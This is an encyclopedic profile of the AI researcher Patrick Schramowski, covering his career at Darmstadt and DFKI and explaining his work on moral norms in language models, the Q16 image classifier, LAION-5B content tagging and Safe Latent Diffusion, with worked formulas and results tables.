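# Patrick Schramowski: career and main works

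## Career and institutions, from Dortmund to Darmstadt

Patrick Schramowski is a German computer scientist who studies what language and image models learn about right and wrong from human data, and how developers can use that knowledge to build safeguards. His most cited paper, which has 16 authors, presents LAION-5B, an open dataset of image links and captions, parts of which were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. He was first author on a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about moral norms in language models and on the paper introducing Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers an image generator away from nudity, violence and similar content.

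### Studies, start-ups and doctorate

According to *Patrick Schramowski*, his page on his Darmstadt lab's website, Schramowski studied computer science at the University of Dortmund, for a B.Sc. from 2011 to 2014 and an M.Sc. from 2014 to 2017. During his master's degree he worked in start-ups, first as chief technology officer of MateApps from 2014 to 2016, then as chief executive of Leanamics and co-founder of Pflegix until 2017.

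In 2017 he moved to the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) to start a doctorate in Kristian Kersting's machine learning group, now the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab. He worked on other subjects there before ethics. His earliest paper listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is from 2018 and deals with mathematical optimisation. In 2019 he contributed to a study that used specialised cameras to examine plants, and he and his lab colleague Alejandro Molina designed a new component for neural networks. His first paper on moral choices appeared the same year, with Sophie Jentzsch as first author and the cognitive scientist Constantin Rothkopf among the co-authors. Schramowski later thanked Jentzsch and Rothkopf in particular, writing that without their help he might never have taken this direction.

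In his doctoral thesis, *Self-Supervised Learning of Machine Ethics* (2023), Schramowski examined whether models absorb moral norms from raw text and images. He submitted it on 25 January 2023 and defended it on 20 March, for the degree of Dr. rer. nat., the German doctorate in the natural sciences. His supervisor, Kersting, was the first referee, and Alexander Fraser, then a professor at LMU Munich, was the second. Fraser had written papers with Schramowski on moral norms in multilingual language models.

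According to his timeline, Schramowski took up a second post, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), in 2022, about a year before he defended his doctorate.

### The institutions and how they connect

Most of the affiliations on Schramowski's papers are connected to Kristian Kersting. DFKI's *Kristian Kersting appointed AAAI Fellow* describes him as professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at TU Darmstadt, head of a DFKI research department and founder of the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence (hessian.AI). Schramowski was a doctoral student in Kersting's lab at TU Darmstadt from 2017 to 2023.

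Schramowski works at the Darmstadt site of DFKI, in the Foundations of Systems AI (SAINT) department, which Kersting heads. DFKI, a research company with sites across Germany, opened a laboratory in Darmstadt in 2022 and later made it a permanent site. TU Darmstadt marked the permanent site's first anniversary in February 2026 (*One year of DFKI in Darmstadt*, 2026). The site has two other research departments. Jan Peters heads the one for learning robots, and Carsten Binnig heads the one for decision support from large amounts of data.

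The department's name refers to building one AI system out of several kinds of algorithm. On DFKI's *Foundations of Systems AI*, Kersting gives the example of a road sign. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is good at recognising the sign, but reasoning is needed to conclude that a limit of 120 km/h makes no sense in a small village. His group handles that reasoning with logic and probability. TU Darmstadt says SAINT also researches AI safety, which is meant to stop models from producing harmful output, and Schramowski works mainly in this area.

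hessian.AI is wider and looser. PyCon DE's *hessian ai* describes an association of 13 universities in the state of Hesse that does research, trains specialists and supports start-ups. Schramowski has used it as an additional affiliation since at least 2022. A paper that credits TU Darmstadt, hessian.AI and DFKI therefore need not come from three separate teams. Often it comes from one circle of people around Kersting, and DFKI's Darmstadt office is itself at the university.

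*Jenia Jitsev*, Helmholtz's profile of a LAION co-founder, describes LAION as a non-profit research organisation that wants to democratise AI. According to the article *LAION Roars*, the group opened a Discord server in March 2021, two months after OpenAI presented the image generator DALL·E, and paid for its computers partly through crowdfunding. It was still small in 2023, when The Star's *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher’s free database* described a team of volunteers around Christoph Schuhmann, who taught physics and computer science to German teenagers.

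Schramowski is a member of LAION and a co-author of *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022), but there is no sign that he had a founding or leading role in the organisation. The paper lists his affiliations as LAION, TU Darmstadt and hessian.AI, and does not mark him as one of the equal first or senior contributors. His profile on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face also shows him as a member of LAION's organisation there.

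The last institution is the Center for European Research in Trusted AI (CERTAIN), a consortium that is legally part of DFKI. It works on guarantees for AI systems and ways to certify them, and held its kick-off event on 19 September 2023. In May 2026, CERTAIN listed Schramowski on its executive board, with a research question about technical safeguards for autonomous AI systems, and Kersting on its advisory board. By November, its *Who we are* page still listed Kersting but no longer listed Schramowski, either on the board or in the team. His seat on the board therefore seems to have ended between May and November 2026. CERTAIN gives no reason, and the change alone is not evidence that he left DFKI.

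### His post as of late 2026

Sources describe Schramowski as a researcher, a senior researcher or a research group leader, partly because they date from different times. His own timeline lists him as "Researcher at DFKI (SAINT)" from 2022 onwards. Around 2024 he went by senior researcher at DFKI and hessian.AI. In October 2025 his DFKI staff page, *Dr. rer. nat. Patrick Schramowski*, listed him under Foundations of Systems AI in Darmstadt without a job title. In August 2026 he introduced himself as a research group leader at DFKI, although the timeline on the same page still listed him as "researcher".

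These labels do not contradict each other, since a group leader at a research institute is also a researcher. As of late 2026, he is best described as a researcher in DFKI's SAINT department in Darmstadt who leads a research group, though the source for his leading a group is his own account. His publication record is consistent with this description. He was usually first author on the main papers of his doctoral years. Since 2024 he has been last author on several papers, including the one on LlavaGuard, a model that checks images against a safety policy. In computer science, the last author is often the senior researcher on a project.

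### Collaborators

Kersting is the constant. He supervised the thesis and is a co-author of nearly everything Schramowski has published, before and after the doctorate.

Rothkopf advised on the moral-norms papers and co-wrote most of them between 2019 and 2023. The work needed someone from outside computer science because researchers must measure people's moral norms before they can claim that a model shares them.

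Later, the master's theses of Manuel Brack and Felix Friedrich led to joint papers with Schramowski. Friedrich first published with him in 2021, on explanations for the output of language models, and Brack in 2022, on models that explain what they find in an image. Both went on to doctoral research in Darmstadt. Brack is a co-author of Safe Latent Diffusion, and both he and Friedrich co-wrote all three journal and conference papers that dblp records for Schramowski in 2025. Friedrich reports in *Felix Friedrich* that he has since joined Meta's research laboratory FAIR in Montreal as a postdoctoral researcher.

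### Self-supervised learning, embeddings and vision-language models

Schramowski's methods all start from models that others have already trained, and use what those models have learned. Stealing will serve as the single example of how that learning works.

In supervised learning, people label every training example with the right answer, such as "dog" for a photo of a dog, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. Labelling is slow and expensive, and it does not scale to billions of examples. Self-supervised learning takes the answers from the data itself. The training program hides part of a text, and the model predicts the missing part. Schramowski gives the example "It is criminal behavior to", where "steal" or "murder" would be a good guess for the next word. The GPT models learn this way, by predicting the next word. BERT, another language model, fills gaps anywhere in a sentence,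 so it might have to predict "criminal" in "It is … behavior to steal".

The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise *p*, the probability of the word that actually appeared in the text. The penalty for one prediction is −log *p*, using the natural logarithm. If the word was "steal", the penalty is about 0.7 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gave it only 0.01. The goal of training is to minimize the total penalty over all the texts.

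People write "criminal" near "steal" much more often than they write "kind" near it, and a model that predicts their sentences well has to encode this somehow, even though no one tells it that stealing is wrong. It encodes their prejudices in the same way. GPT-2, a 2019 model, learned from 8 million web pages, far more than its makers could have read and checked.

What the model has learned about a word, a sentence or an image takes the form of an embedding, a list of numbers. One can treat the list as the coordinates of a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Things that people use in similar ways get similar embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows **a** and **b**:

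cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The upper part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The lower part divides by the lengths of the arrows, so that only their directions count. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model represents "steal" as (4, 3), "rob" as (3, 4) and "greet" as (−3, 4). Each arrow has length 5, so we divide the sum of the products by 5 × 5 = 25 to get the similarity. For "steal" and "rob", this is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96. For "steal" and "greet", it is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0.

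The embeddings of "steal" and "donate" can lie fairly close together simply because both words concern property that changes hands, so high similarity alone is not a moral judgement. Reading moral norms out of an embedding requires a comparison that separates approval from relatedness, and Schramowski devoted much of his doctoral work to finding one.

A vision-language model extends all this to pictures. Schramowski's early image work used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the web. One part of CLIP turns images into embeddings, and another turns texts into embeddings in the same space. During training, the model receives a batch of images and a batch of texts and predicts which belong together. Each correction moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own text and further from those of the others. The texts came with the images, so here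 too no one had to label anything by hand.

Once trained, such a model can sort pictures into categories for which it never had labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. For a photo of someone pulling a purse out of a stranger's bag, the model computes the photo's similarity to "The image shows a theft" and "The image shows a gift", and the sentence with the higher score becomes the label. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of animals and objects, Schuhmann and colleagues report 11.5% as the best earlier zero-shot accuracy and 76.2% for CLIP.

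CLIP can only compare images with text, but other vision-language models can also take an image and a question and write an answer word by word, as a chatbot does. A user can ask such a model whether the photo breaks a rule against depicting crime and get the reasons along with the verdict.

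## Doctoral research on moral norms in language models, 2017 to 2023

Schramowski's research on ethics began with Sophie Jentzsch's master's thesis, "Never put a sock in a toaster", which he supervised with Rothkopf and Kersting. Jentzsch tested whether a machine can learn human dos and don'ts from text. The four turned the thesis into a conference paper in 2019. According to the contribution statements in Schramowski's doctoral thesis, he and Jentzsch developed the algorithm together, and she did most of the data processing and early experiments.

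### The Moral Choice Machine

High similarity alone is not a sign of approval, so the algorithm, called the Moral Choice Machine, compares one question with two opposite answers:

1. Put the action into a question, such as "Should I steal?"
2. Write a "yes" answer ("Yes, I should") and a "no" answer ("No, I should not").
3. Turn the three sentences into embeddings and compute the cosine similarity between the question and each answer.
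4. Subtract the "no" similarity from the "yes" similarity.
5. Repeat this with nine other questions, such as "Is it okay to steal?" and "Is it polite to steal?", and take the average.

For a question **q**, a "yes" answer **a** and a "no" answer **b**, the score is

score = cos(**a**, **q**) − cos(**b**, **q**)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "Should I steal?" has a similarity of 0.40 to the "yes" answer and 0.75 to the "no" answer. The score for this question is 0.40 − 0.75 = −0.35. If the score for "Is it okay to steal?" is 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25, the average is −0.30, and the method classifies stealing as a "don't".

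To find actions to test, Jentzsch and Schramowski took about 20,000 verbs from a word model trained on Google News. They ranked the verbs by how much closer they lay to pleasant words like "peace" than to unpleasant ones like "prison", and kept the 50 highest as "dos" and the 50 lowest as "don'ts". Then they scored these 100 verbs with the Moral Choice Machine, which ran on a different model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. The dos averaged −0.007 and the don'ts −0.369. The dividing line was therefore around −0.2 rather than zero, so a score is only informative when compared with other scores. The two rankings correlated at *r* = 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

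No people had rated the actions, so the correlation shows only that two models trained on different texts scored them similarly. The lists also suggest that the scores reflect how pleasant an action is as much as whether it is right. "Sightsee", "picnic" and "brunch" were among the ten highest-scoring dos, and the don'ts included "rot" and "suppurate" alongside "murder" and "torture".

The same procedure also picks up prejudice. When the researchers used questions like "Was the plumber here today?" with the answers "Yes, he was" and "Yes, she was", it associated nurses and receptionists with women, and plumbers, presidents and philosophers with men.

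Positive adjectives could raise the method's score for a harmful act, even though they made the act no better. "Harm people" scored −0.058, one of the lowest values in that round of tests. "Harm good people" scored −0.035, and "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored +0.019.

In 2020 Schramowski and Cigdem Turan, a colleague in Kersting's lab, led an extended journal version, *The Moral Choice Machine*, which covered actions with more context. The method rated killing living beings as objectionable but killing time as fine, and helping as good unless one was helping a thief. Schramowski wrote the code for learning from different collections of text, and Turan trained the final models. They could compare the same choices across collections and follow how the scores changed over time. This fits the idea that the method measures the norms of whoever wrote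 the texts, rather than anything fixed about right and wrong.

### MoralDirection

*BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, December 2019) used the newer language model BERT in the Moral Choice Machine and argued that better language models also give better moral scores. The method still needed a question and a pair of answers for everything it scored. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) introduced MoralDirection, a method that removed this restriction. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2022.

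MoralDirection uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the straight line along which a set of points is most spread out. The researchers chose 54 verbs, some clearly good ("compliment"), some clearly bad ("murder") and some neutral ("go"). They put each verb into the ten question templates, computed the questions' embeddings with a version of BERT for whole sentences, and averaged the embeddings for each verb. Only the verb differs from one set of questions to the next, so the 54 resulting points should differ mainly in how acceptable the actions are, and the line of greatest spread is the moral direction.

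To score a new phrase, one multiplies its embedding **u** by the direction **m**, an arrow of length 1:

score = **u** · **m**

The researchers then divided each raw score by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", so that results lie between −1 (don't) and 1 (do). Again with made-up numbers, suppose **m** is (0.6, 0.8) and a phrase's embedding is (−3, 1). The phrase's raw score is −1.8 + 0.8 = −1.0. If "kill people" has a raw score of −4.0, the phrase's final score is −0.25. This method doesn't require answers, and the phrase doesn't have to be a question.

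The direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the verbs, more than any other single direction. When the researchers picked verbs at random, the share fell to 14.73% on average, and the scores matched human judgements moderately or not at all. The result therefore depended partly on which verbs the researchers chose, even though they gave the algorithm no labels.

This time the researchers surveyed people, in two studies that Turan and Schramowski helped to design and Nico Andersen, an education researcher, conducted. In the first, 29 students in Darmstadt answered 117 questions with "yes" or "no". Some questions contained only a verb ("kill"), but most added context ("kill time"), which changed people's answers significantly. In the second, people on the crowdworking platform Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the same questions. The researchers excluded those who failed control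 questions or almost always gave the same answer, which left 234 participants from ten countries. Most were from Brazil, India, Britain and the United States, while four were from Nigeria and one was from Ethiopia.

BERT's scores correlated strongly with the answers, at *r* = 0.78 in Darmstadt and *r* = 0.79 online, but a selection from the published results shows large errors on some phrases. The human columns run from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes).

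| Phrase | MoralDirection | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT distinguishes killing people from killing time, which a list of forbidden words could not do. But it scores eating meat as low as stealing, contrary to the view of a clear majority of the online group. The two groups disagree about guns, so no single score can match both.

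A harder test used 966 pairs of statements that differ in a few words, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. MoralDirection picked the more acceptable statement in 84.16% of the pairs without any training on the task, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Filtering toxic text

Schramowski also used the direction in a filter to keep another model, GPT-2, from producing insults and hate speech. GPT-2 draws each new word, or piece of a word, from a shortlist of likely candidates. The filter adds each candidate to the text so far, uses BERT to score the whole passage, and removes candidates that push the score below a threshold. It always keeps at least five candidates so that the text can continue. Because the filter doesn't change GPT-2 itself, it could also work with other text generators.

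Schramowski and colleagues tested the filter on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of 100,000 sentence beginnings. GPT-2 completed each one ten times, and Perspective API, a commercial tool, rated how toxic the completions were. When the beginning was already toxic, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion in 87% of cases without the filter and in 31% with the filter at a threshold of 0. For harmless beginnings, the rate fell from 47% to 7%.

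Part of that drop occurred because the researchers had also enlarged the shortlist from which GPT-2 draws its words. With the larger shortlist and no filter, the figures were 71% and 29%. The filter's effect is still large against this fairer baseline. The filter did better than PPLM, a method that steers GPT-2 from the inside and reached 49% and 17%, although the PPLM figures come from only 10,000 of the beginnings.

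Raising the threshold to 0.5 barely reduced toxicity further (29% and 6%) but made the text noticeably more positive. Given a prompt about being 99 percent sure that it was "someone being an …", GPT-2 now continued with "angel in my life". The researchers note that Perspective API has its own biases. A low toxicity rating also doesn't mean that a completion is sensible.

### Correcting a network through its explanations

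In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski and Wolfgang Stammer, another doctoral student in the lab, studied how people can detect and correct a model that has learned the wrong thing. They extended Stefano Teso's framework of explanatory interactive learning, in which a model shows which parts of an image led to its decision and a person marks the parts that should not count. In their main case, a network had to tell healthy sugar beet leaf samples from diseased ones in images from a camera that records many wavelengths. It reached 99% accuracy, which was suspiciously high for such a difficult task. Its explanations showed that for diseased samples it relied on the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently when the leaf was diseased. The researchers then marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the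 network with a penalty for relying on it. Accuracy fell to 95%, but the network now used the leaf spots. When they replaced the background of the test images with average values, the original network's accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected network still reached 82%. The correction worked less well on ordinary colour images, where the network never fully stopped using the background. Schramowski was responsible for the many-wavelength data and Stammer for the colour images.

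### What the thesis claims

Schramowski's central claim is that a system that learns to represent language better will also learn more accurately what people consider right and wrong. His comparison of models supports this for short phrases. An older set of word embeddings correlated weakly with human answers, the Universal Sentence Encoder correlated moderately with the same answers, and BERT correlated more strongly. From this he concluded that a model that has seen bad content can help to detect it, an idea he later applied to images with the classifier Q16.

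The thesis opens with a disclaimer that the models' output does not establish what is actually right or wrong and that nobody should use it for advice. Schramowski did not aim to teach machines morality or to show that they can understand it. When he writes that a model "reflects" norms, he means that it mirrors its training data, not that it thinks about the norms. He uses "moral" only for whether an action is acceptable under common rules, leaving aside its consequences and the person's character. BERT was trained mostly on English books and the English Wikipedia, so it may mainly mirror the norms of English-speaking countries today.

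In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) applied MoralDirection to Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. Katharina Hämmerl of LMU Munich was first author and Schramowski third of seven. They tested one model that covers all five languages and, for comparison, a separate model for each. On translated versions of the original questions, the multilingual model's scores correlated with the earlier participants' answers, with correlations ranging from 0.74 for Czech to 0.86 for English and Chinese. However, the questions dealt with things like killing and greeting, and were not designed to reveal differences between cultures.

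The researchers therefore turned to film subtitles and examined the translated sentence pairs whose scores differed most. Most of these differences were plain mistakes. The multilingual model gave the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift". "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") got 0.90 in German and −0.62 in English. The models relied heavily on single words and handled negation poorly.

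Finally, they gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people place on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They first had to reword several items because the models handled words like "not" poorly. None of the models matched the average answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China. The scores differed between languages, but not in the way that people in those countries differ. The comparison was imperfect, since many of the human samples came from universities and leaned left, and a language only roughly represents a culture. Even so, the study clearly limits the thesis, because it shows that a model can agree with people that murder is worse than smiling and still be a poor guide to what a particular society thinks.

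Studies of newer models by other researchers had similar results. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. The models' preferences differed from people's, sometimes strongly, and varied with the language of the question. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that scores for English differed significantly from those for other languages on several moral foundations, which is evidence against the simple explanation that models impose English norms on every other language.

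### Delphi and the problem of many moralities

Jiang and colleagues taught a model moral norms directly instead of reading them out of it. They trained their system, Delphi, on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements and presented it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Schramowski called the experiment partly a failure. In September 2022 he asked the public version whether it was okay to carry a gun in various places. It answered "It's okay" for Texas and "It's illegal" for Germany, which he accepted, but also "It's okay" for Florida and for anywhere in the USA, which he counted as wrong. A few questions are weak evidence against a system of that size, and these are as much about law as about morality. He also objected more broadly that one set of trained parameters may not be able to represent the differing opinions of different societies. This objection applies equally to MoralDirection,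 which gives every phrase a single score, and Schramowski himself cites the multilingual results in support of it.

Talat and colleagues criticised Delphi on more basic grounds in 2021, arguing that "a model that generates moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms" (quoted by Hämmerl and colleagues). Schramowski's disclaimer answers this as long as MoralDirection only describes what is in a model. The answer is weaker when the score is used to restrict which words GPT-2 can produce, because the filter then enforces the norms found in the model, including BERT's negative score for eating meat. Schramowski replies that people should stay in control of such systems and be able to correct them.

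He suggested that future models keep some moral knowledge outside their trained parameters, either in a database that users could edit as norms and laws change or in the prompt. Developers of later models have adopted only part of this proposal. In 2025 and 2026 they mostly put values into a chatbot through further training after it had learned from raw text. They wrote down how it should behave and rewarded answers that people or other models judged to fit that description. They also gave it instructions in the prompt, which are much easier to change than trained parameters.

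## LAION-5B and safer image generation, 2021 to 2024

### Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images

Schramowski had used what BERT had learned about bad behaviour to restrain GPT-2's output, and with Q16 he applied the same idea to images. Q16 is named after question 16 of *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that dataset makers fill in to document their data. The question asks whether the data, seen directly, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety".

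Nobody can check a large dataset for offensive images by hand. The RedCaps team looked through 50,000 of the dataset's 12 million images and found one with nudity. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) used CLIP to flag images for human review. Schramowski designed the method, wrote the code, ran the experiments and checked the flagged images.

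The researchers first gave CLIP examples of what people object to, taken from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral). They treated the 962 pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 above 3.5 as counterexamples.

Like the Moral Choice Machine, Q16 compares each item with two opposite poles. At first these were the sentences "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative", and each image was labelled according to the closer one. This worked about as well as an ordinary image network that the researchers had trained on all the rated pictures. They then improved the poles by prompt tuning, which adjusted the two sentence embeddings so that the rated pictures lay closer to the correct one, while CLIP itself stayed unchanged. Sixty rated pictures were enough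 for an accuracy of more than 90%, and the full training set of about 1,500 gave 96.3%.

Schramowski concluded that CLIP had learned from the web what people find offensive. In one comparison, the same type of network scored 85% after training on ImageNet and 91% after training on CLIP's web data. But CLIP's data was also far larger and came with text, so the offensive pictures may not be the reason for the higher score.

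For the audits, the researchers used only pictures rated below 1.5 as bad examples. Q16 flagged 40,501 of ImageNet's 1.33 million images (3.0%) and 43,395 of the 1.74 million in OpenImages (2.5%), another standard dataset. The largest groups in ImageNet were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. Q16 also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders, which few people would want to remove from a dataset of animals and objects. The other flagged pictures included swastikas, Ku Klux Klan uniforms and abused women, some of which an earlier search by hand had missed. One OpenImages picture, labelled "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face", showed American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison.

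A second model wrote captions for the flagged pictures, and word clouds summarised the captions for a human reviewer. The researchers advised against deleting pictures automatically, because Q16 mainly reflects the judgments of the people who rated the examples.

### His part in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was more than 3,000 times the size of either dataset. To build it, Schuhmann and colleagues collected image links and their accompanying texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used CLIP to discard pairs whose text didn't match the picture, removing about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

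The team tried to filter out illegal content but kept pictures that were merely offensive, and tagged them so that users could decide what to leave out. Two classifiers, Q16 and a detector for pornographic and sexualised content, produced the tags. The detector alone flagged 3% of the images, roughly 175 million. For Q16, the paper shows a word cloud of the most frequent concepts in the English part, including pornography, weapons, violence, murder, slavery and racism. Q16 could also tag Halloween costumes and pictures from films, games and comics.

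Schramowski generated and analysed the Q16 tags, helped with the other content tagging, and wrote the paper's passages on tagging. He also contributed to its discussion of ethics and society, as did Jenia Jitsev and Ludwig Schmidt. Others led the project, built the crawling system and trained the models.

The paper recommended the dataset only for academic research and warned against relying on the tags to create a safe subset for products. The developers of Stable Diffusion nevertheless trained it on the English part of LAION-5B without excluding the tagged pictures, and released the model to the public. Schramowski's next project addressed the unsafe images that the model could generate.

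### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise. During training, the developers add random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. They leave out the caption for some examples, so the network also learns to predict noise without one.

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates which part is noise, the program subtracts a little of that estimate, and the process repeats around 50 times until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of numbers called latents, and converts the latents into pixels at the end.

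The prompt enters through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one noise estimate without the prompt, **n**, and one with it, **p**. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and the program exaggerates it by a factor *g*:

estimate = **n** + *g* × (**p** − **n**)

A larger *g* makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

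### The safety term

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third estimate, **s**, to each step. The network makes it from a text that lists what the picture should not contain, such as "hate", "violence", "nudity", "weapons" and "cruelty". Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) then steers away from that text in the same way that guidance steers towards the prompt:

estimate = **n** + *g* × (**p** − **n** − **γ**)

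**γ** = **μ** × (**s** − **n**)

The factor **μ** decides, separately for each number in the grid, how strongly to steer:

μ = min(1, *k* × |p − s|) if p − s < λ, and otherwise 0

The threshold λ selects the numbers at which the prompt seems to lead towards the unwanted content. The safety scale *k* sets how quickly the correction reaches full strength. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the accompanying text describes a factor that cannot exceed 1, which requires "min".)

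Here is one step for two numbers in the grid, with invented estimates, *g* = 5, *k* = 1,000 and λ = 0.01:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Without prompt, n | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With prompt, p | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| With unwanted content, s | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| p − s | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| μ | 1 | 0 |
| γ | 0.20 | 0 |
| Estimate without SLD | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Estimate with SLD | −0.40 | 0.60 |

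For the first number, p − s is below the threshold, and *k* × 0.10 is 100, which the cap reduces to 1. The estimate becomes 0.10 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.40. For the second number, p − s is above the threshold, so SLD leaves the estimate unchanged.

Two further settings control the timing. SLD doesn't intervene during a warm-up period, so the overall composition can take shape first. Momentum adds part of the earlier corrections to the current one, which makes the correction stronger where earlier ones went in the same direction. Momentum builds up even during the warm-up.

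The researchers proposed four combinations of settings, from weak to maximum. The weak one usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave a nude oil painting unchanged. In their examples, the medium one put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger ones put it in something closer to a dress. None of this requires retraining, although the third estimate adds computation at every step.

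### I2P and the results

To test SLD, Schramowski and Brack, who contributed equally to the paper, needed prompts that lead to inappropriate images. They searched Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion images with their prompts, for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they collected the prompts for up to 250 of the top images. After removing duplicates, they published the remaining 4,703 prompts as Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P).

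Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so blocking bad words would have stopped very few of them. The prompts came from real users, but the researchers chose them because they had probably produced inappropriate images, so the rates below don't describe ordinary use.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images for each prompt. An image counted as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or the NudeNet classifier detected exposed genitals. The table also gives the FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better).

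| Setting | Warm-up steps | *k* | λ | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

Without SLD, the rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. The researchers also tried a negative prompt, a common technique that replaces the model's estimate without a prompt with its estimate for unwanted content. This lowered the rate to 18%, about the same as medium SLD, but always changed the picture substantially.

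Schramowski had thus helped build both SLD and Q16, one of the two classifiers used to evaluate it. Q16 tends to flag harmless images, and Schramowski and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate at roughly 9%, the share of images still flagged with maximum SLD. If the classifiers wrongly flag 9% of harmless images and miss no bad ones, the true rates of bad images would be about 33% without SLD and 4% with the strong setting. False alarms alone would therefore make SLD look less effective than it is.

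Shared blind spots would have the opposite effect. Q16 relies on CLIP, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. SLD could therefore move an image away from what CLIP associates with violence, so that Q16 no longer flags it, while a person would still object to it. The researchers asked people to compare images made with and without SLD, but only on quality and how well they matched the prompt. The drop from 39% to 13% is good evidence that SLD removes much of what Q16 and NudeNet detect, but it is less certain how much SLD removes of what people find inappropriate.

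Depending on the setting, 62% to 64% of judgements rated the SLD image as equal to or better than the original in quality, and 59% to 61% rated it as equal or better at matching the prompt. These figures include ties, so the remaining judgements, more than a third in each case, preferred the original. Together with the rise in FID, this suggests a small loss of quality, although the paper claims none.

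### The "ethnic bias" experiment

In another experiment, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "[country] body" for 50 countries, generated 100 images for each, and counted explicit images using NudeNet alone, without Q16. On average, 35% of the images contained explicit nudity, but for "japanese body" the figure was over 75%. The training data had the same bias. Of the 100 images closest to "japanese body" in the English part of LAION-5B, about 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

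With strong SLD, the average fell to 9.25% and Japan's rate to 12%. This measure, which is independent of Q16, also showed a large effect, at least for nudity. The bias did not disappear, as countries with high rates before still tended to have higher rates afterwards, with a correlation of 0.52.

The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training images. The first two rows below use maximum SLD and the last uses strong SLD.

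| Test | 1.4 | 1.4 with SLD | 2.0 | 2.0 with SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual prompts | 35% | 6% | 29% | 5% |
| I2P, all prompts | 39% | 9% | 40% | 10% |
| "[country] body" | 36% | 9% | 12% | 6% |

Filtering sexual images greatly reduced nudity in the country test but had no effect on the other I2P categories. SLD helped in both versions, and combining it with filtering worked best against nudity.

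### The dispute over unfiltered data

Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu had warned against training on such data before LAION-5B existed. In a 2021 paper on image datasets, they wrote that feeding AI systems the world's beauty, ugliness and cruelty but "expecting it to reflect only the beauty ...". Later that year, in *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, and found pictures and texts containing rape, pornography, racist slurs and malign stereotypes. LAION introduced better tags in LAION-5B partly in response.

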